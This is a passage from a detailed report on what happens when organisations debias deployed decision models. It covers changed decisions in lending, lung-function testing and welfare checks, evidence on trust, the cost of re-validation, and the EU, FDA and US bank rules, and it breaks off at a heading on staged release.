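In the earlier example, of every 1,000 applicants, the lender's debiased model accepted 76 whom the old model had refused, 60 women and 16 men. If the lender had used the old model for three years, with 1,000 applicants a year, it would find about 180 women and 48 men in its files who might have received a loan.

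These people don't all have the same claim. The old model disadvantaged women, so that bias doesn't explain why it refused the 48 men. Their decisions may have changed because of retraining noise or a better estimate of their risk. OPTN limited its correction to Black candidates who could show that the race adjustment had delayed them. A lender would also need a rule for who qualifies, because a changed decision alone doesn't prove that bias caused the old one.

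The lender can invite refused applicants to apply again, but it can hardly cancel a loan because the debiased model would have refused it. OPTN likewise gave waiting time back to some candidates without subtracting any from others. If the lender can make only 220 loans a year, approving all 180 women at once would use most of them. OPTN also had a limited supply of kidneys, so it corrected candidates' priority instead of promising them transplants.

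All of this depends on old records. A lender that deletes refused applications after a year can't find the people it refused more than a year ago, just as the hospital couldn't correct the dates of patients who had no laboratory results.

### Lung function: the same result can help and harm

A lung-function test measures how much air a person can breathe out and how fast. Doctors compare the result with the value an equation predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Older equations also used race, and generally predicted lower values for Black people than for white people. A Black patient could therefore appear healthier than a white patient with the same measured lung function.

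In 2022, the Global Lung Function Initiative published a replacement equation that is effectively a weighted average across racial groups. Diao and colleagues projected its effects in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024. They applied both equations to 17,067 participants in an American health survey and scaled the results up to the 249 million people aged 6 to 79 who could complete the test. About 12.5 million people, or 5%, would gain or lose a finding of impaired breathing.

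The effects differ by race and by how an organisation uses the result. The table shows net changes for Black and white people, while the totals include all groups and changes in both directions.

| Use of the test | Total affected | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding low lung function without blocked airways | 9.62 million | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Barring people from firefighting jobs | 2.28 million | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
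| Rating work-related impairment as moderate or severe | 1.58 million | 638,000 more | 938,000 fewer |
| Paying disability compensation to veterans | 413,000 | $1.10 billion more a year | $0.52 billion less a year |

For example, suppose a Black veteran breathes out 2.4 litres in the first second of the test. If the old equation predicts 3.2 litres for her and the new one predicts 3.6, her score falls from 75% to 67% with no change in her lungs. The firefighting standard in the study bars anyone below 70%, so she can no longer apply. But her disability payments go up, because the veterans' scheme gives a 10% rating for scores from 71% to 80% and a 30% rating for scores from 56% to 70%.

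Diao and colleagues cite a study in which surgeons who saw race-neutral lung-function results were less likely to recommend lung-cancer surgery for Black patients. Some of those patients could miss a cure, while others could avoid an operation that their lungs were too weak for.

Whether a flip counts as "upward" or "downward" therefore depends on which organisation is using the result. The veteran's flip would be downward for a fire department but upward for a disability office. The developer of such a tool has to count flips separately for each use, and the overall figure of 5% doesn't show who benefits.

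### Why accuracy doesn't settle the lung question

The old and new equations predicted symptoms, hospital admissions and deaths about equally well. The difference in the C statistic, a measure equivalent to AUC for yes-or-no outcomes, was never much more than 0.01. As on the research datasets, many classifications changed even though accuracy was similar.

This measure averages over all possible thresholds, while a doctor or employer uses only one or a few. At the usual cut-off for abnormal results, the new equation flagged more of the Black participants who had or later developed health problems, but also more of those who did not. Diao and colleagues do not determine how many of the new findings are disease that the old equation missed and how many are false alarms. The old equation denied people care and compensation if most of the findings are real, but the new one bars healthy people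 from jobs if most are false.

### How far to trust the projections

The projected totals describe possible changes, many of which may never happen. The United States has about 1 million active firefighters, so most of the 2.28 million people whose eligibility would change will never apply for such a job. The payment figures compare what veterans would receive under each equation, so the full shift would happen only if the government also reassessed existing claims.

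In the kidney case, only 109 of the 274 eligible patients at one hospital received their correction, despite a binding order and a deadline. Projections that assume everyone will apply a new formula can therefore overstate how many people it will affect.

Adoption of the lung equation is also still under way, and the American Thoracic Society's *ATS is On a Mission to Take Race Out of* describes efforts to speed it up. Mass General Brigham reports that physicians and researchers successfully proposed changes to the American Medical Association's impairment guides that advise against using race in lung tests. Those guides influence disability and workers' compensation decisions, so some of the projected changes could occur.

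More corrections of this kind are likely. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes how a growing number of medical specialties and institutions are abandoning race-based tools. The Markup reports that 42 risk calculators still used race or ethnicity in March 2025.

### Flips among people whose own score stays the same

Diao and colleagues also recalculated the American lung-transplant waiting list as it stood in 2020, when lung function still affected a candidate's priority. Of the 1,399 candidates, 1,243 would have changed position. For 611 of them, the priority score was unchanged, and they moved only because others did.

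Counting only changed scores would have left out these 611 people, almost half of everyone who moved. The same problem arises whenever an organisation ranks people for a fixed number of places. If an employer interviews the ten highest-scoring applicants and a correction moves one person into the top ten, someone else drops out, even if their score hasn't changed. The employer should compare the lists of interviewees before and after the correction, not just the scores.

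But a high count doesn't necessarily mean large effects. Black and Asian candidates would have moved up 21 places and waited about four days less on average. Hispanic and white candidates would have waited about one day longer. The candidate who gained most would have moved up 150 places and waited 4.6 weeks less.

### Amsterdam's welfare checks

Amsterdam's system, Smart Check, was a trained model, so it is closer to the models in the earlier experiments. It assessed welfare applications and flagged those that seemed to need further investigation by a city employee. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model used 15 data points and learned from historical data. The unfavourable decision was selection for investigation, not refusal of a benefit.

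The city tested the model for bias before using it, including by age, country of birth and nationality. When it found bias, it revised the model and tried the new version on real applications. Some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to a summary by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city had also found that the system was not effective, according to an account from the Pulitzer Center.

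A revision that reduces one bias can create another, especially if staff can investigate only a fixed number of cases. Suppose a city investigates 200 of every 1,000 applications, and a revised model stops selecting 40 migrants. The city can then investigate 40 other people. If 30 of them are women, the gap between migrants and other applicants may shrink while a gap between women and men opens. A city that tested only for nationality would see an improvement. It could check for the problem by running both versions of the model on the same applications and sorting the changed decisions by sex as well as nationality.

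The new applicants may also have differed from the people in the historical data. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* investigated the project using several versions of the algorithm and data on its assessments of real applicants, which the city had released after a public records request. Outsiders can check more with such material than with a single fairness score.

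Amsterdam ran a pilot first, so it could stop before making the model a permanent part of its welfare system. This limited how many past decisions it might have to reopen. But the pilot used real applications, so any applicant the model wrongly selected could already have faced an unnecessary investigation.

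## What changed decisions do to trust

One argument for keeping churn low is that changed decisions can make people trust an organisation less. No study seems to have measured trust before and after an organisation debiased a deployed model, so the argument relies on evidence from other settings. The best of that evidence is about people who work with a model's advice, and it supports limiting new errors more than it supports limiting churn.

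People see changed decisions differently depending on their role. An applicant usually gets one decision and can't tell that the old model would have decided otherwise. A loan officer who uses the model every day may notice that it now rejects the kinds of applicants it used to accept. An expert who approved the old model now has to vouch for a system that behaves differently from the one that was tested.

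### The weather study behind the claim

Di Gennaro and colleagues support the claim about trust by citing a study of weather forecasts, *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020). Burgeno and Joslyn asked psychology students to advise schools on whether to close for snow, and paid them for good advice. In each round, a student saw one forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday, both for Wednesday's snowfall, and advised closing if they expected six inches or more. The student then learned how much snow had fallen and rated their trust in that week's forecasts on a six-point scale.

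A forecast counted as consistent if Monday's and Tuesday's figures matched, and as accurate if Tuesday's figure matched the snowfall. The researchers varied consistency and accuracy separately in three experiments. The table shows by how many points each fault lowered trust, with the effect size (Cohen's d) in brackets. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Experiment | Students | Loss from inconsistency | Loss from inaccuracy |
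|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 0.14 (0.24) | 0.42 (0.79) |
| 2 | 162 | 0.20 (0.34) | 0.39 (0.69) |
| 3 | 158 | 0.35 (0.61) | 0.45 (0.79) |

So inconsistency did reduce trust, but inaccuracy reduced it more every time.

The third experiment is the most relevant to churn. In the first two, only half of the revised forecasts crossed the six-inch mark, so the other half left the sensible advice unchanged. In the third, every revision crossed it, much as a flip crosses a decision threshold, and inconsistency reduced trust more than in the other two. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

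The third experiment also separates changes for the better from changes for the worse:

| Monday's forecast | Tuesday's forecast | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 3.70 |
| Wrong | Right | 3.21 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3.11 |
| Right | Wrong | 2.89 |

Students trusted a corrected forecast less than one that had been right all along. But an organisation with a biased model can only correct it or leave it wrong, and in the first two experiments students trusted corrected forecasts significantly more than those that stayed wrong. In the third, the difference was not statistically significant. Burgeno and Joslyn concluded that forecasters shouldn't sacrifice accuracy for consistency, though the way fairness researchers cite them might lead a reader to expect nearly the opposite.

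Distrust didn't build up much either. Each fictional forecast provider was consistent or inconsistent for six rounds in a row, but trust showed a significant trend in only one of 24 such blocks. The students seem to have blamed the individual forecast rather than the provider.

### From a snowstorm to a loan

A revised forecast is about the same storm, and people expect it to draw on newer information. The students gave Tuesday's figure at least seven times as much weight as Monday's. A lender that replaces its model changes the rule, but it may have learned nothing new about the applicant. She may reasonably ask why her result should depend on the month she applied.

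The students also saw both forecasts, while most applicants see only one decision. The main exceptions are people who apply again and people whose status the organisation reviews regularly, such as credit card holders or benefit recipients. A snow forecast can also be checked within a day, but a refused applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid, so she can't tell a correction from a new error.

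Some of the differences between weather forecasts and lending decisions could make the effect on trust larger. Burgeno and Joslyn warn that people may tolerate inconsistent advice less well than inconsistent forecasts. They mention field research suggesting that conflicting evacuation orders before Hurricane Katrina were one reason some African Americans did not evacuate. A loan refusal is closer to an order than to a snowfall estimate. The weather study therefore makes it plausible that changed decisions affect trust, but it can't be used to estimate how much trust a lender would lose at 15% churn.

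### Applicants

Krco and colleagues argue that a man who loses a favourable decision may see the change as unfair if nobody can explain why he lost it when other men kept theirs. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on anyone.

The closest evidence is a survey by Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*. They told members of the public that two equally good models can disagree about the same person, and asked each respondent how fair this was in one of eight situations. Respondents were more likely to think the outcomes might be unfair than to think the organisation shouldn't use a model at all.

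Respondents had clearer views on what to do when the models disagree. They preferred to let a human expert decide and strongly opposed deciding at random, which was the least popular of six options. Debiasing methods such as EGR and some versions of TO decide certain cases at random, so a lender that used one could expect complaints, even though some philosophers defend lotteries as the fairest way to handle such cases.

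They also strongly opposed simply using the original model's decision. A low-churn method does something similar when it keeps the old decision in a contested case. The comparison is loose, because the original model in the survey had no history of use and no known bias. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that people will find a decision fairer because an earlier model made it.

The survey measured opinions about fairness in imagined cases, and no respondent had a decision of their own reversed. Meyer and colleagues cite research showing that people who see a model as fair also tend to trust it, but that correlation can't show how much an actual reversal would reduce trust. A churn figure also counts upward and downward flips equally, though they seem unlikely to have the same effect on trust, since someone who gains a loan has little reason to complain.

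### Staff who use the model's advice

Staff have more opportunity than applicants to notice a change. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will return to hospital. The model is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions for some of her patients, even though the model is more accurate overall.

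To test this, Bansal and colleagues had online workers play a game in which they decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead have the game compute the correct answer, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern, such as always being wrong about blue squares. Workers could earn money only by learning the pattern.

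Halfway through the 150 objects, some workers got an updated Marvin that was right 85% of the time. If the update introduced no new errors, they earned more than workers who got no update. If it made Marvin fail on objects it used to get right, they had to learn its pattern of errors again and earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate version.

This follows from the payments. Over 100 objects, a worker who knows the old pattern accepts the 80 correct answers and earns $3.20. Suppose the update moves all of Marvin's errors to objects she has learned to accept. Of the 80 answers she accepts, 65 are now right and 15 are wrong, so she earns $2.60 and loses $2.40, leaving $0.20. If the update only removes errors, she still earns $3.20 by following the old pattern, and she can earn $3.40 once she learns where Marvin has improved.

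This experiment measured earnings, not trust. The workers' losses after a bad update came from trusting the model too much, as they kept accepting advice that had become wrong. Adam and colleagues say that such errors erode trust, which they define as the probability that a user accepts the model's prediction. Trust may well fall once users notice the errors, but the errors harm decisions before then.

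### Why new errors matter more than churn

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a *compatibility score*:

compatibility = cases that both models get right ÷ cases that the old model gets right

A score of 100% means the update introduced no new errors. In the earlier COMPAS experiment by Krco and colleagues, the old model classified 739 of every 1,000 people correctly. ROC introduced 88 new errors, so both models were correct for 739 − 88 = 651 people, and compatibility was 651 ÷ 739, or 88%.

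| Method | Churn | New errors per 1,000 people | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC | 13.6% | 88 | 88% |
| Adversarial | 16.5% | 87 | 88% |
| LFR | 24.5% | 142 | 81% |
| EGR | 31.1% | 215 | 71% |

Adversarial debiasing flipped 29 more predictions per 1,000 than ROC without introducing more new errors, because the additional flips were corrections. If court staff had learned to overrule the old model in those cases, a correction would cause little more than some unnecessary checking. But a new error in a case where they had learned to accept the model's advice could lead directly to a wrong decision.

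Even counting only new errors can overstate the problem, because users may catch some of them. Bansal and colleagues call an update *locally compatible* if it introduces no errors in cases where a particular user has rightly trusted the model. A loan officer who always checks self-employed applicants herself, for example, can catch a new error among them. A lender could therefore ask its staff which recommendations they usually accept without checking, and look for new errors there first.

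Ordinary updates can have low compatibility too. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 cases and then on 5,000. For predicting deaths in hospital, a simple model's AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but its compatibility was only 40%. Compatibility was between 53% and 76% in the other five combinations of model and dataset. Two hundred cases is very little training data, so compatibility would probably be higher when an organisation replaces a mature model.

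A team can improve compatibility by adding a training penalty for cases that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. In the tests, a moderate penalty increased compatibility with little loss of predictive performance. Bansal and colleagues also tried penalizing any departure from the old model's predictions, but that encourages the new model to copy the old one's mistakes. They preferred the first penalty, which allows the new model to correct those mistakes.

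Like loss-only churn, both the score and the penalty rely on the recorded outcomes being correct. If those outcomes are a biased manager's hiring decisions, accepting a woman the manager rejected counts as a new error, and penalising it would preserve the bias.

### Helping staff adjust

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term *update opacity* for cases where even experts can't tell why a new version of a model treats the same information differently from the old one. For example, a doctor might enter the details of two patients who are alike in every relevant way, one before an update and one after, and get different diagnoses. The doctor can't tell whether the model has improved or got worse.

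Hatherley argues that this could slow relearning. Staff might also defer to the new version because they are tired or assume the latest version must be better. One objection is that human experts change their minds too. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions about the change, and that a model may affect far more decisions than any one expert does. The argument is philosophical, and Hatherley didn't measure how long staff take to adjust.

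After debiasing, a lender can tell staff that the change closed a gap between men and women, but that doesn't explain why a particular man was refused, especially if the decision changed because of retraining noise. Staff also need to know which kinds of applicant the new model treats differently and how reliable it is for those applicants. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a paper on how people come to rely on AI, cites an argument that trust depends on what users expected as well as on the results. A warning before the switch might therefore work better than an explanation after a surprising refusal.

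### Experts who approved the old model

Experts who approved the old model may work with it less often than staff do, but they have to judge whether the replacement is better. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested how well people make this kind of judgement. Participants watched a software agent play a simple game, corrected its moves, and then chose between the original agent and an updated one. The analysis covered 280 people, who had been warned that updates can make an agent worse.

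Some participants compared the agents on the same game board where they had given their corrections. When the update had made the agent worse across many boards, these participants chose the better agent only 42.0% of the time. Others, who saw a board where the two agents' scores differed most, chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw.

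This suggests that experts reviewing a debiased model may approve one that does damage elsewhere if they look only at the cases that prompted the complaint about bias. They should also see the cases where the old and new models differ most. Choosing which cases to show is harder for a lender than it was for Solomon and colleagues, who could use each agent's true score to choose the board. A lender can find the largest differences in predicted risk, but often can't tell which model is right. The study's participants also weren't domain experts, and nobody's livelihood depended on the game.

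Di Gennaro and colleagues argue that experts will trust a debiased model more if they can understand what changed. This was one reason they built readable concepts into COMMOD, but they didn't ask any experts whether the concepts increased their trust.

An ordinary explanation may not help much, because it describes only how the current model reached its decision. Hatherley suggests explanations that compare two actual decisions, for example by showing why the old model accepted one applicant and the new model refused a similar one. These explanations would still be approximations, and a convincing but wrong one could lead experts to accept a harmful change. Too much information could also overwhelm the experts.

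Nobody seems to have tested whether people react differently when they learn that a decision changed to correct a bias. Knowing the reason could make the change seem legitimate. It could also anger a man who concludes that he lost his loan so the lender could meet a target for his group.

### The trust lost by leaving a bias in place

An organisation that keeps a biased model to avoid changing decisions also risks losing trust. In the weather experiments, inaccuracy reduced trust more than inconsistency did, and Burgeno and Joslyn cite earlier work in which distrust lasted long after forecasts had become accurate again. If the same is true of lending, delaying debiasing makes trust harder to regain, and a debiased model may not restore it immediately.

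If wrong refusals reduce trust, the disadvantaged group is likely to lose the most. In the earlier equalized-odds example, the old model refused 85% of the women who would have repaid, compared with 42% of the men who would have. The larger loss of trust among women is an inference from these error rates, because none of these studies compared trust between groups before and after a correction.

A bias can also become more widely known than individual flips. A woman who is refused a loan can't see the lender's acceptance rates, but an audit such as Relman Colfax's reports on Upstart can make a gap in them public. Even women who got a loan then have a reason to distrust the lender. Most applicants won't learn of a flip unless they reapply or the lender tells them.

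Closing the gap may not restore trust. A lender that levels down, as ROC did on the Adult dataset, would disappoint many men without giving women any more loans.

A lender could measure these effects when it replaces its model. It could survey men and women, including people it refused, before and after the switch, and tell a randomly chosen half of them why the model changed. Comparing the two halves would show whether the explanation helped. To learn whether the fairness correction itself affected trust, the lender would also need a comparison group whose applications still went through the old model. Continuing to use that model for some applicants is hard to justify once the lender knows it is biased.

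## Deciding what must be re-validated, and at what cost

Di Gennaro and colleagues also argue for keeping churn low because an organisation may not have to repeat every test if the new model stays close to one that experts have already tested. No study seems to have measured this saving. A simple calculation suggests that it is large only if someone has to review every changed decision. Under the main rules for high-risk AI, medical devices and banks, the number of changed decisions does not determine when tests must be repeated.

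### What validation involves

Validation means checking that a model works as intended and finding out where it fails. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) divides the work into three parts: examining the model's design, data and assumptions; comparing its outputs with what later happened; and continuing to monitor it in use. Reviewers need enough expertise to challenge the developers, and enough independence and influence to get the model changed. The bank also documents the work and decides who must approve the model.

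Di Gennaro and colleagues cite a medical example of how much expert work this can take. *A framework for validating AI in precision medicine* (Tsopra et al., 2021) sets out seven steps for testing models that predict how patients with an aggressive type of breast cancer will respond to treatment. The validation team has to specify the model's intended use, its target patients, the timing of the evaluation, the test data, the safeguards for those data, the performance measures, and how the model will explain its predictions. Statisticians need doctors for some of this, for example to judge whether an explanation makes medical sense.

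If developers later debiased such a model, its intended use and the patients it is for would stay the same, but the performance results and explanations would describe a model no longer in use. The data safeguards might also need review, because a method such as threshold optimisation (TO) requires each patient's group at decision time.

How much work a lender has to repeat therefore depends on the debiasing method:

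| Check | Separate thresholds on the old scores | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Design and assumptions | Review the thresholds only | Repeat |
| Accuracy of the scores | Still valid | Repeat |
| Acceptance and error rates by group | Repeat | Repeat |
| Expert case review | Cases between the old and new thresholds | Flips at any score, and some unflipped cases |
| Data | Check the protected attribute, if it is a new input | Check any new training data |
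| Documents and approval | Update | Update |

### Does less churn mean less work?

Suppose a lender makes 50,000 decisions a year and is choosing between two debiased models. One would change 4,000 of those decisions (8% churn) and the other would change 12,000 (24% churn). An expert needs ten minutes to review each changed decision. The statistical tests, documentation and approval meetings take another 1,000 hours for either model.

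| | 8% churn | 24% churn |
|---|---|---|
| Changed decisions | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Hours to review all of them | 667 | 2,000 |
| Total hours, with fixed work | 1,667 | 3,000 |
| Cases needed for a sample | 351 | 373 |
| Hours to review the sample | 59 | 62 |
| Total hours, with fixed work | 1,059 | 1,062 |

If experts review every changed decision, the model with a third of the churn needs a third of the review time. The overall saving is 44% rather than 67% because some of the work stays the same however many decisions change.

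But experts rarely need to review every case. To estimate how often they disagree with the changes, to within 5 percentage points, they need a random sample of 351 cases for the first model and 373 for the second. Sampling makes the total work almost the same for both models, because a sample's precision depends mostly on its size, not on the number of cases it comes from.

Reviewing every flip makes sense when each one affects an existing customer or patient. If a lender plans to cut the credit limits of 4,000 current customers, it may want someone to check each cut first. The American transplant programs likewise had to find records for each patient whose waiting time they corrected. Past applications that a lender uses only as test cases don't need individual review.

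A comprehensive audit can take several months, partly because engineering, legal and compliance teams have to coordinate, according to *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026). Reducing the number of flipped decisions does little to shorten the audit.

Churn also doesn't count validation work on cases whose decisions stayed the same. A lender that uses the score to set interest rates, for example, would have to validate the new rates too.

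Other systems may depend on the scores too. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where one model estimates the risk of surgery and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. An update that makes the first model more accurate for elderly patients may make the unchanged second model perform worse, because its developers tested it with the old risk estimates.

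The reason for the flips can matter more than their number. If 12,000 decisions flip because the lender lowered one threshold from 0.50 to 0.45, an expert can assess that change and look at some of the cases it affects. If 4,000 flip because of a retrained neural network, there may be no simple rule to assess. Readable changes such as COMMOD's could therefore save more expert time than low churn alone, but Di Gennaro and colleagues didn't test this by timing experts.

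### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring and credit assessment. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must carry out a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets requirements such as those on data, human oversight and accuracy. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page.

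A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Debiasing a credit model does not alter its purpose, so an unplanned debiasing is substantial only if it affects compliance.

Debiasing is meant to change how a system treats different groups, and Schnurr proposes that regulators take a significant change in bias as a sign that compliance may be affected. The definition covers changes in either direction, so even an improvement might count. But the boundary is unclear, and in June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on it. In one of Schnurr's examples, an employer retrains a hiring model on the latest year of applications, and its performance shifts slightly across demographic groups. In another, the employer adjusts the scoring weights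 and lowers the shortlist cut-off, which can change the risks without any new code or data. TO makes a similar kind of change.

If a lender makes a substantial modification to a model it bought from a vendor, it becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties. Post-processing is the natural technical choice for such a lender, but it could be expensive if it counts as a substantial modification.

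The new assessment may involve less work than it sounds. Providers of credit and employment systems do it themselves, without an outside body. The EU's non-binding general guide to product rules also lets providers skip tests on aspects that the modification didn't affect. Small, readable changes could make it easier to show which aspects stayed the same.

Providers can also plan for debiasing in the first assessment. For instance, they could specify that they will adjust the thresholds within a stated range if the gap between groups exceeds 5 points. An adjustment within that range would be a planned change and probably not a substantial modification.

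None of these high-risk duties apply yet, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment also changed Article 43, but the explanation in the official text on EUR-Lex concerns AI in regulated products and does not mention the rule on substantial modifications.

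The transition rules could discourage some organisations from debiasing. High-risk systems on the market before the new dates stay outside the duties until their design changes significantly, according to Modulos, a company that sells AI governance software. A private lender that debiases its model in 2028 might therefore take on duties it could otherwise have avoided. Debiasing before December 2027 would avoid this problem, although discrimination law applies whether or not the Act does.

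To sort flips by race or health status, an organisation also needs permission to use sensitive data. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus extends the legal basis for some of this processing when the purpose is to detect bias.

### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them, through a *predetermined change control plan*. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

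Suppose a tool for detecting skin cancer misses more cancers on dark skin than on light skin. The manufacturer could plan to retrain the tool with more images of dark skin and test it on 2,000 new images. It would release the update only if the tool found more cancers on dark skin than the current version and missed no more on light skin. This rule would also prevent levelling down.

Without an authorised plan, many changes to devices cleared through the FDA's common 510(k) route need a new submission if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A few flips involving missed cancers could be enough to require one, even though thousands that make no difference to treatment might not be.

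A plan works only for biases that the manufacturer can foresee. If users discover an unexpected gap between groups, the fix may fall outside the plan.

### American banks: more freedom to decide

American bank regulators loosened their guidance in April 2026. The previous version, which the FDIC (2024) published for the banks it supervises, called for banks to validate any material change to a model's structure or technique, and any redeveloped model, before using it. Smaller adjustments needed an independent review. Under that wording, a debiased model trained from scratch would need validation, while new thresholds might need only a review. Banks were also supposed to review every model at least once a year.

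The new guidance leaves much more to the bank's judgment. The timing and type of validation can depend on the "frequency and scope of model changes", among other things. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it if it adds controls, such as usage limits or closer monitoring. A bank might use this exception to replace a seriously biased model quickly.

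The guidance is also not enforceable. Regulators won't criticise a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act against violations of the law and unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it doesn't cover generative AI.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists other documents that the national bank regulator withdrew at the same time, including a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance. The regulators plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, so the guidance may change again. For now, the older distinction between redeveloping a model and adjusting it is still a useful starting point for a bank's own policy.

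### Step 1: compare both models on the same cases

An organisation should start with the checks that affect no applicants. The first is to run both models on the same recent cases and count the decisions that change. Because the applicants are the same, differences between two samples can't distort the comparison.

The team should record every random seed so that a reviewer can reproduce the decisions and tell which flips the experts approved. Narla found that Fairlearn's version of TO gave different results in otherwise identical runs, even with fixed seeds for the underlying models. TO has its own random seed, which Narla had not set.

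A paired comparison can still give the wrong answer about whether the gap narrowed. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, tested this in simulations. They updated models over ten periods, kept a frozen copy of each original, and ran both versions on the same new cases. For each audit they calculated

change in gap = average over the periods of (|updated model's gap| − |original model's gap|)

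where the vertical bars mean the size of the gap, whichever group it favours. A negative number means the update narrowed the gap.

In one setting, they ran 2,000 audits of the gap in true positive rates, with 1,250 cases per period. They calculated two kinds of 95% interval for the change, both using the *bootstrap*, which draws thousands of new samples from the audit data and recalculates the change for each. The percentile interval contains the middle 95% of these results. The basic interval is its mirror image around the original estimate, so the two are equally wide but can lie in different places.

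A difference of up to 0.5 points counted as no meaningful change. An audit was conclusive only if its whole interval lay above, below or inside that range.

| | Percentile interval | Basic interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals containing the true change | 92.2% | 84.6% |
| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong conclusions | 3 | 43 |
| Inconclusive audits | 1,919 | 1,581 |

The basic interval produced more definite conclusions but was wrong 14 times as often. Thirteen of its 43 wrong conclusions were that the gap had narrowed when it had not meaningfully done so. An organisation that chose its method after seeing the results could easily pick the one that made its update look successful.

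The percentile interval isn't always better. In another of their simulations, it contained the true change in 12% of audits, compared with 69% for the basic interval. An auditor therefore has to choose the method in advance and justify it for the particular comparison.

Part of the difficulty comes from measuring the size of a gap without its direction. Even if a model treats two groups identically, chance will produce a small gap in almost any sample, sometimes favouring one group and sometimes the other. These gaps all count as positive when direction is ignored, so the average estimated gap is above zero.

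This makes successful debiasing look less effective than it is. Suppose the old model has a 5-point gap in true positive rates, the debiased model has none, and 500 people in the smaller group and 2,000 in the larger would repay. With acceptance rates of about 50%, Ceross and Zhu's calculation implies that the debiased model would appear to have a 2-point gap on average, so the measured improvement would be about 3 points instead of 5. Averaging over ten periods makes the estimate more stable but doesn't remove the error, because each period contains the same error.

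The lender can avoid this by also reporting the gap with its direction, such as the men's rate minus the women's. Chance errors in that figure cancel out on average.

Re-validation should report each group's rates as well as the gap between them. In an example with American census data, Ceross and Zhu found that updating the model narrowed the gap in false positive rates by 0.7 points when every record counted equally, but widened it by 0.5 points when records were weighted by the number of people each represented. Black people's false positive rate rose in both versions, which the gap alone would not have shown.

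These simulations involved routine updates to simple models, where changes in the gap were often small. A debiased model that closes a 20-point gap should be much easier to assess. The results matter more for a lender trying to show it has removed the last few points of a gap.

### Step 2: have experts review flips by group and direction

The lender should then ask experts to review a sample of the flips. A simple random sample may include too few of the rare but important ones. Over 50,000 decisions, the lender's debiased model with 15.2% churn would flip 7,600, but only 600 of those flips would deny a woman a loan that the original model would have approved. A random sample of 400 flips would include about 32 of those 600.

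Sampling each kind of flip separately is better. The table shows how many cases of each kind experts need to review to estimate their rate of disagreement to within 5 points.

| Flip | Number | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Women who gain a loan | 3,000 | 341 |
| Women who lose a loan | 600 | 235 |
| Men who gain a loan | 800 | 260 |
| Men who lose a loan | 3,200 | 344 |
| All | 7,600 | 1,180 |

At ten minutes per case, reviewing the sample takes about 197 hours, compared with 1,267 hours for reviewing every flip. A lender that can accept a margin of 10 points needs about a quarter to a third as many cases.

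Reviewers shouldn't know which model made which decision, or they may favour the newer one. They should also see some cases where the decision didn't change, since both models can make the same mistake. If the lender uses scores to set prices, reviewers should pay particular attention to the ones among these whose scores changed most.

The lender should decide beforehand what would stop the release. For example, it could send the model back to the developers if reviewers disagree with more than a fifth of the refusals among women who lose a loan. Otherwise, after months of work, people will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

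### Step 3: run both models in parallel

In a parallel run, both models score live applications, but only the old model's scores determine the decisions. This can reveal problems that don't appear in old test data, such as a missing input or an unexpected mix of applicants. It also shows how the new scores would affect pricing and other systems before any applicant gets a different decision.

The older bank guidance recommended testing both the original and the adjusted model against later outcomes, and taking a failure to outperform the original as a sign that the adjusted model needed more work. If the lender compares only accuracy, that test could block a debiased model that closes a large gap between groups but is half a point less accurate. The lender should therefore count fairness as part of performance and state in advance how much accuracy it is willing to lose.

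Parallel running also can't show whether the people who would gain a loan under the new model would repay it, because the old model still refuses them. The lender can observe repayment among people who would lose a loan, because the old model still accepts them. It may therefore learn about the harm from new refusals long before it learns about the benefits of new approvals.

### Step 4: release the model in stages

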